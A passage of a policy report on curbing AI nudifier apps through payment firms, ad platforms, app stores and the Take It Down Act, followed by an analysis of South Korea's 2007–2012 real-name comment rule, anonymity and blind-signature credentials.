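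Most large payment firms already ban nudifiers, so the sites disguise what they are selling. Bellingcat found more than a dozen payment options for Clothoff and a related site, and the operators swapped many of them in and out within weeks. One option sent customers through a website that looked like a computer repair business. The payment companies hadn't noticed where the money was going, but they acted quickly after Bellingcat contacted them. PayPal, Patreon and Shopify each shut down an account or site, and an account at the payment company Stripe stopped working.

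Customer checks alone don't solve this problem. G2A told Bellingcat that only verified businesses could sell on its marketplace and that it audited them periodically. The suspected sellers listed companies in Delaware and New Zealand, which could presumably produce registration papers. A payment firm is more likely to catch a disguised nudifier by making a test purchase than by checking its paperwork.

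In August 2025, 48 attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies, asking what they were doing about fake nudes and urging them to do more, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). The letters could make it harder for a company to later claim that it didn't know about the problem.

### Advertising and search

Nudifiers also need new customers, and many have found them through ads on social media. In June 2025, Meta filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the local company behind a group of nudifiers called CrushAI. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), the company had repeatedly got around ad review after Meta removed its earlier ads. Meta asked the court to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms, so even a complete victory would leave CrushAI free to keep operating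 and to advertise elsewhere.

Meta alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 ads through at least 170 business accounts, CNN reported. This averages about

87,000 / 170 ≈ 510 ads per account,

so an account could be very useful to the company before Meta closed it. While preparing its article on the lawsuit, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudifiers. Meta removed them after Indicator reported them.

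The ads continued after the lawsuit. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, Patane found four separate networks of Facebook pages that advertised nudifiers between August 2025 and March 2026. In one case, 20 pages ran ads for ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, which all led to sites with the same design. Some sites contained code to show a harmless page to automated checkers and the real service to people. The ads had also become vaguer, promising "spicy" or "naughty" videos instead of offering to undress someone.

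About 45,000 accounts on X posted more than 74,000 times to promote one nudifier between April 2025 and February 2026. Patane thinks the accounts were very likely automated or fake. They averaged fewer than two posts each, so banning each account after its first post would prevent less than one further post per account.

Search engines have a similar problem. Marketers who earn a commission on new customers planted PDFs advertising nudifiers on dozens of government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust, and Google showed the PDFs in its results. Even if a search engine removes a nudifier's own site from its results, it can still lead people there through a PDF on a university's server.

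Companies can make these tactics less profitable by sharing what they find. Between the end of March and June 2025, Meta gave other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses linked to nudifiers. AI companies warn each other about suspicious accounts in a similar way, and both kinds of sharing are voluntary. Meta acknowledged that some operators quickly register new addresses to replace the ones it blocks, much as robocallers move to new phone companies.

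### App stores

Apple and Google have more control over apps than over websites, because they review an app before listing it and can remove it from their stores. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found nudifying apps in both stores. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, though the researchers counted 27. Google removed 31.

Such apps remained in the stores after these removals. The group's follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, found that both stores were running ads for them in some search results and suggesting related search terms. The apps it identified had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue over their lifetimes. These totals cover all uses of the apps, so they don't show how many people made fake nudes.

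Many of the apps present themselves as harmless tools for swapping faces in photos. Indicator reported in June 2026 that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown had tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make a fake nude of a real person. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. A reviewer who reads only an app's description would miss this, but testing the app with a few photos would probably reveal it.

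In July 2026, Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. He argued that the companies were aiding and abetting illegal conduct by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a share of the revenue, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). If a court accepted this argument, the city could penalise two American companies without identifying any of the apps' developers. The letters covered far fewer apps than the 109 that failed the researchers' test.

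App stores can make a service harder to find, but they can't shut it down alone. Clothoff continued on the web and Telegram after both major stores removed it and most social platforms banned it. Having to look for it may put off people who would have tried it on impulse, but nobody appears to have measured how many. The usual measures, such as sites closed or apps removed, don't show how many fewer fake nude images people make.

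### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a federal law that President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Enforcing this ban depends on finding the offender. Since 19 May 2026, the law has also required online platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks, whether or not the offender has been found.

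If a pupil anonymously posts a fake nude of a classmate on a social network, the classmate, or someone acting for her, can send the platform a signed request that shows where the picture is, states that she didn't consent to its publication and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Nobody has to find out who posted it or which tool made it. The FTC, which also enforces the Do Not Call rules, can seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation from a platform that doesn't comply.

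The removal duty has large gaps. It covers services that mainly host users' posts and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent, but it exempts e-mail. It probably doesn't cover a nudifier that only sends each picture back to the customer who ordered it. A platform abroad with no American assets could ignore the FTC. A slightly altered copy of a picture may not count as identical. The victim has to find the picture first, and she may have to send a new request each time it appears somewhere else.

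Authorities have seized sites that specialise in such images. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized web addresses that it said had published fake nudes of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, Manhattan's district attorney announced the seizure of 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). A seizure can make a whole site unreachable at its old address, even if its owner is unknown. Seizure is a separate power from the removal duty, so neither case shows how well ordinary platforms respond to victims' requests.

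The main criticism of the removal duty is that it encourages platforms to remove lawful material. Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use false requests to censor journalism, satire or legal pornography. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the law's criminal provisions but feared that people would misuse the removal process. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

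The incentives support this criticism. Suppose a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a picture is unlawful, and that the FTC would certainly penalise it for wrongly leaving the picture up. The expected penalty for leaving it up is

0.01 × $53,000 = $530.

The law protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, so they risk almost nothing by removing a picture. The FTC won't catch every mistake, so the expected penalty is lower than the full penalty, but it would still usually exceed what a platform earns from one picture. A platform that gets thousands of requests also has little time to investigate each one before the 48-hour deadline.

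American copyright law partly addresses wrongful removals. It penalises people who knowingly make false removal requests, and it lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice to have it restored. The Take It Down Act does neither. Adding a counter-notice would help some people whose lawful posts were removed, but copyright law requires the sender to give their name and address. Under the same rule, an anonymous critic whose satire a platform had wrongly removed would have to give up their anonymity to get it back.

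## South Korea's real-name rule and the cost to anonymity

From July 2007 to August 2012, large South Korean websites had to verify the identity of everyone who posted a comment. This rule is the most studied attempt by a democracy to make online speech traceable. The evidence that it reduced abuse is mixed, and the country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down.

### How the rule worked

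A woman who wanted to comment on a news story gave the website her name and her resident registration number, a national identity number, which the site usually had a credit-rating agency check. She could then comment under a nickname. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's August 2012 decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the site had to keep her details until six months after her comment came down. If nobody deleted the comment, the site might keep them indefinitely.

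Other readers saw only a commenter's nickname, but the site could connect it to a person. According to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the site had to disclose who had written a comment if somebody sued over it. Investigators could also ask for the records.

The rule followed several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and viciously attacked individuals. People also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). At first the rule covered news sites with at least 200,000 users a day, and web portals, video-sharing sites and similar sites with at least 300,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, left out blogs and social networks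 because it considered them private.

### Did people become less abusive?

The commission's own figures show little change in malicious comments. The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective* reports that such comments made up 13.9% of the messages the commission studied in 2007. Myers (2012), writing for the Poynter Institute, put the later fall at only 0.9%. If that means percentage points, the share fell to 13.0%. The 2007 figure may include months when the rule already applied, in which case the comparison would understate the rule's effect.

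Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger fall. They collected posts from a big portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and counted those containing any of 34 swear words. They compared the 60 days before and after the rule began, then made the same comparison for the previous summer, when there was no rule.

| Share of posts with swear words | Before the rule, 2007 | After the rule, 2007 | First period, 2006 | Second period, 2006 |
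|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with one post a month | 19.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Users with more than 15 posts a month | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| All users | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |

Swearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.7 points over the same weeks of 2006. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, swearing stayed at 4.7%. This suggests the rule made some people more careful, at least for two months.

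Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had sworn in the month before the rule. None of those who posted only once swore again in the next month, but 58% of the heaviest posters did. Of everyone who had sworn in July 2006, 30% swore again the next month. By this comparison, light users improved and heavy users got worse, although the table shows swearing among heavy users falling by half. The results probably conflict because the 2006 group mixed light and heavy users. Someone who posts every day has many more chances to swear again than someone who posts once a month, with or without a rule.

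Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found the opposite. They studied 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two weeks before the April 2012 election. By then the government had announced the end of the rule, and only five of the sites still verified identities. On those five, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the others. The gap was widest among people who wrote ten or more comments (18.5% against 7.2%) and much smaller among those who wrote one to three (15.4% against 12.6%).

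The comparison does not show that identity checks made people ruder, because nobody assigned the sites at random and the five that kept the checks may have attracted angrier readers. Those sites also had only 71 heavy commenters, so a few very abusive people could have changed the result. Still, if the checks were a strong deterrent, the sites that kept them should have had less abuse than the others.

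Commenters who signed in through a social network, where others could see their profile, were abusive in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% for everyone else. They may have cared more about what their friends thought than about whether the police could find them. But people planning to be abusive may also have chosen not to sign in that way.

Researchers also disagree on whether the rule silenced people. One Korean study found that the number of people posting fell to about a third of its earlier level, but Cho and Kim point out that the study covered only the ten days before and after the change. On the nickname forum they studied, daily posts fell from 462 to 388 over three weeks, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months, both rose with the political news.

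All these studies measured how people wrote or how much they posted, not whether the police caught more offenders. An offender could give another person's name and number. The portals Naver and Daum introduced checks in the summer of 2007. More than nine million Naver subscribers then reviewed their usernames and erased 104,000 of them, "possibly due to identity theft or other reasons", an official told Kim (2007) in *Identity Theft Hits Portal Sites*. The ministry did not know how many of the erased usernames involved theft, but for those that did, the site's records would have led the police to the wrong person.

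### Thirty-five million stolen records

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, equivalent to about 70% of South Korea's population. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) lists names, mobile phone numbers and e-mail addresses among the stolen data. IAPP's *Real name system to see its demise* (2011) adds passwords and resident registration numbers, which are national identity numbers and much harder to replace than passwords.

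The law blog Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argued that the real-name law made the breach worse. The law gave sites a legal reason to hold identity records for longer. But most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, so repealing it would not by itself have removed those records. Within weeks of the breach, the government said it would go ahead with plans to scrap the real-name system.

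Foreign companies mostly avoided the rule. In 2009, Google turned off uploads and comments for YouTube users whose country setting was South Korea, so users chose another country. The commission neither blocked YouTube nor fined Google. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). Korean companies had to pay to check identities and protect the data, while competing with foreign sites that did neither. A government can impose such a rule on foreign sites only if it is willing to block them, as the FCC is with foreign phone companies.

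### The ruling of August 2012

An online newspaper, Media Today, and three people who had tried to comment anonymously challenged the rule. The court accepted that preventing abuse and helping victims were legitimate aims. It also rejected the argument that the rule amounted to censorship, because officials did not review what people wrote. But it found that the rule restricted speech and privacy more than necessary.

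The judges thought the police could usually find an offender through an internet address or other traces. An offender might escape by using someone else's computer, but under the rule an offender might also escape by giving someone else's registration number. Victims could ask a site to remove or block a comment, and the courts could punish the writer afterwards. The rule instead required everyone's details to be collected in advance, treating citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

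The court then weighed the rule's benefits against its harms. The commission's research had shown no significant fall in defamation or insults, and users could move to foreign sites. The rule might also keep people silent because they were unsure what the law prohibited. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not comment at all. Stored records could leak, and officials who obtained them might use them for other purposes.

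Some identity checks survived the decision. In *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021), the court also struck down a separate rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns, which it had upheld in 2015. But in December 2022 it voted five to four to allow checks on public institutions' own message boards (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). Public support also remained high. In a November 2020 poll cited in *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system* (Shin, 2021), 80% of respondents supported a real-name system to prevent malicious comments.

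### Who needs to be anonymous?

The US Supreme Court had considered a similar question in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down an Ohio law that required election leaflets to carry the name and address of the person responsible. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Ohio could punish fraudulent or libellous leaflets directly without making every author give a name.

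*McIntyre* protects political speech, so it would not necessarily prevent a government from checking the identities of a phone or cloud company's customers. Ohio also required the author's name on the leaflet itself, whereas South Korea let commenters hide their names from the public.

Son and Jeong (손 and 정, 2019) wrote opposing essays in *인터넷 실명제* ("The internet real-name system") on whether South Korea should require real names online again. Son, a lawyer, argued that whistleblowers, sexual minorities and critics of powerful people need anonymity to avoid retaliation. Jeong, a law professor, replied that a name requirement punishes nobody, and that people whose speech is legal can speak under their own names.

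Park Dae-sung's case is a good answer to Jeong. Under the name "Minerva", Park criticised the government's economic policy and predicted the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Prosecutors charged him over his posts and sought up to five years in prison. A court acquitted him in April 2009, but only after his arrest and trial. A cautious critic might decide not to risk prosecution, even with a good chance of acquittal.

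Companies' real-name policies can cause similar problems. In November 2010, Facebook removed an Egyptian page commemorating a man killed by police because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page had more than 400,000 followers, and there were plans to use it to document election fraud. Facebook restored the page after someone in the United States agreed to act as administrator.

Victims of abuse may also need to hide from a particular person, and people without identity papers may be unable to pass any identity check. *Anonymity, Privacy, and Expressive Equality* (2015) argues that name checks therefore harm vulnerable groups most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and WITNESS have raised related objections to newer systems, the first to the FCC's proposed customer checks and the second to provenance records.

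### Checking fewer people, or locking the names away

One way to reduce these costs is to check only people who do something often enough to cause serious harm. This suits robocalls, which depend on volume, better than it suits comments. On Cho and Kim's nickname forum, people with more than 15 posts a month made up about 10% of users before the rule. They wrote 323 of the 1,022 posts with swear words, or

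323 / 1,022 ≈ 32%.

Checking only those users would have spared nine people in ten but missed about two-thirds of the swearing.

Another way is escrow, in which a trusted party holds the names and releases one only on a court's order. South Korea's rule was a loose form of this, because sites kept names from the public but investigators could ask for them. A stricter version would require a judge's approval and split the information between two organisations, much as the Chinese system for AI agents does, so a thief would have to break into both. But everyone would still have to register, and a later government could weaken the rules for opening the records.

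### Proving a fact without giving a name

A third option is a credential that proves a fact about a person, such as being an adult or a human, without revealing who they are. One method uses blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. These let an agency sign a number without seeing it.

Suppose a website wants to give each real person one account, and Mina wants to join. The agency that checks identities has published the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.

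1. Mina shows the agency her identity card. The agency confirms that she has not yet received a token.
2. Her phone picks a random serial number, 19, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 19 × 2³ = 152, divides by 33 and sends the agency only the remainder, 20.
3. The agency signs by raising 20 to its secret power, 7, and dividing by 33. It returns the remainder, 26.
4. The phone removes the disguise by dividing 26 by 2. The result, 13, is the agency's signature on 19.
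5. Mina gives the website 19 and 13. The website calculates 13³ = 2,197 and divides by 33. The remainder is 19, so the signature is valid. The website records 19 as used and opens an account.

Mina can remove the disguise because the secret power reverses the cubing, turning 2³ back into 2. The agency knows Mina's name but has seen only 20 and 26, while the website has seen only 19 and 13. They can't match the two pairs even if they compare records, because a different disguise could have turned another person's serial number into the same 20. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also scramble the serial number first, because otherwise a forger could pick a signature and work out a serial number to fit it.

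With a system like this, South Korean sites could have limited each person to one account without storing registration numbers. If Mina abused her account, the site could close it, and she could not open another until the agency gave her a new token. A hacker who broke into the site would find no names in the tokens.

But the police would find no names there either. If Mina libelled someone, a court could not recover her identity from the token, although her internet address might still identify her. The token also can't show who is using it, so she could sell it to a fraudster. Someone without identity papers would still fail at the first step.

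A designer could add escrow by putting Mina's encrypted name in the token and giving a trustee the key. A court could then order the trustee to reveal her name. Mina would have to trust the trustee to keep the key safe and to refuse requests that no court had approved.
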